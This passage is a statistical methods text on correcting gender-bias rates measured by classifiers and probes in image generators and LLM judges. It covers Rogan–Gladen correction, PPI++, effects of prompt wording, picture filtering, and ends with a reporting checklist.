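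The correction assumes that errors have shrunk the gap between the occupations, so it enlarges a gap that shouldn't exist. Using separate accuracies for each occupation gives the true rate of 0.5 for both. For engineers, A is 0.7 and B is 1, which gives 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. For nurses, A is 1 and B is 0.7, which gives (0.65 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.5.

A probe would make these errors if it used occupation as a cue for gender, as the maximum-margin probe in the section on correlated features did. An external classifier could also make them if it used a hard hat as a cue that someone is a man.

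The same problem arises if the accuracies are measured on explicit prompts but the audit uses neutral ones. The example probe in the section on image generators misclassified 2% of each group on explicit prompts, but it classified 42% of a balanced set from neutral prompts as women. Correcting that figure with the explicit-prompt accuracies gives (0.42 − 0.02)/0.96, which is still about 42% rather than the true 50%.

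Fiedler found a real case in which a shared correction exaggerated an error. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, marked the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But Mistral was worse at marking Gemma's answers, with an A + B − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
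|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same accuracies for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate accuracies | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction nearly tripled the apparent lead of the wrong model, and its interval excluded the true value. Using separate accuracies removed most of this error, but the judge was so poor that the interval became useless. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends checking whether A + B − 1 differs between the things being compared, and warns that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing the accuracies is safe. Gender audits should also compare A and B themselves, because A + B − 1 can match even when A and B differ. In the invented example, it is 0.7 for both occupations.

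### Choosing the prompts and the pictures to count

Teo and colleagues' correction worked for Stable Diffusion even though they had estimated CLIP's accuracies on photographs of celebrities. Their four prompts asked for a photo with the face of an unspecified person.

| End of the prompt | True share of women | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| "one person" | 0.226 | 0.241 | 0.230 |
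| "a human being" | 0.262 | 0.277 | 0.263 |
| "a person" | 0.548 | 0.556 | 0.548 |

Teo and colleagues checked CLIP on the generated pictures and found it 97% to 100% accurate for both genders with all four prompts. These were plain portraits, with little besides the face to mislead the classifier. Pictures of people at work, with helmets, masks and uniforms, would be a harder test.

The choice between near-synonyms changed the share of women by up to 36 percentage points, while CLIP's errors never changed it by more than 2. Even after correcting for those errors, an auditor who used only "a person" would have found a nearly balanced generator, and one who used only "an individual" would have found a strong bias towards men.

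Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, therefore used five wordings for each of their 3,217 prompts, including "a person", "an individual" and "a friend". On five newer generators, "an individual" again skewed the images more towards men than the other wordings did, and "a person" skewed them slightly towards women. The effects were small on average, so the large gap in Stable Diffusion may not be typical of newer models or longer prompts.

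Girrbach and colleagues also dealt well with pictures that show no clear person. They generated 3,217,000 pictures, 200 per prompt from each generator. They located every person in each picture, cropped the picture to that person, and had a vision-language model label the person as female, male or unclear. Cropping keeps the background from affecting the label, but clothing such as a hard hat could still cause errors.

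They dropped pictures with no person, with no one whose gender was clear, or with both a man and a woman. They also dropped a prompt for a given generator if fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures remained. This left 2,293,295 pictures, or 71% of the original set.

Leaving out unclear pictures is better than forcing the classifier to guess, but the rate then describes only the pictures that remain. For the generator Flux, 97% of the occupation pictures remained, compared with 58% of the object pictures, so the rates for occupations depend much less on the filter. If a filter keeps 80% of the people and 30% of those are women, the share of women among all the people could be anywhere from 24%, if everyone removed was a man, to 44%, if everyone removed was a woman. Both extremes are unlikely, but the filter could still remove one gender more often, for example if welders' masks hide more men than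 women.

Filters can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The version of CLIP that discarded most of Lyu and colleagues' clear pictures was 98.2% accurate on the ones it kept.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the vision-language model they used to classify gender on 229 hand-labelled pictures of single people, and it labelled 228 correctly. This is strong evidence of high accuracy on those pictures, but it doesn't give separate accuracies for women and men, or for different kinds of prompt. In one of the study's most extreme results, the classifier labelled only about 1% of the people in pictures of construction jobs as women. It can't have mistaken men for women often, because even a 5% error rate on men would have produced a higher figure. But it could have labelled many of the women as men. Hand-labelling a few hundred pictures from those prompts would show whether it did.

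### Reporting a bias rate from a probe

The following procedure draws on Fiedler's checklist for language-model judges and adapts it to probes.

1. List the prompts, including every wording, and give the number of pictures for each. If a search selected the prompts, say so, because the rate then describes only those prompts.
2. Report how many pictures were left out, and why, for each group of prompts.
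3. Divide the prompts into groups whose pictures look similar, such as office jobs and jobs with protective clothing. Have people label a random sample of about 200 pictures from each group without seeing the prompts or the probe's output.
4. For each group, give the probe's accuracy for women and for men, with the number of pictures behind each figure. For other attributes, do the same for every value.
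5. Give the measured rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction. Use PPI++ if the human labels are a random sample of the same pictures, and Rogan and Gladen's correction if only the accuracies carry over.
6. Calculate the margin of error from both the number of generated pictures and the number of human labels.
7. If the probe's A + B − 1 is close to zero in any group, report the human labels for that group and leave the probe out.
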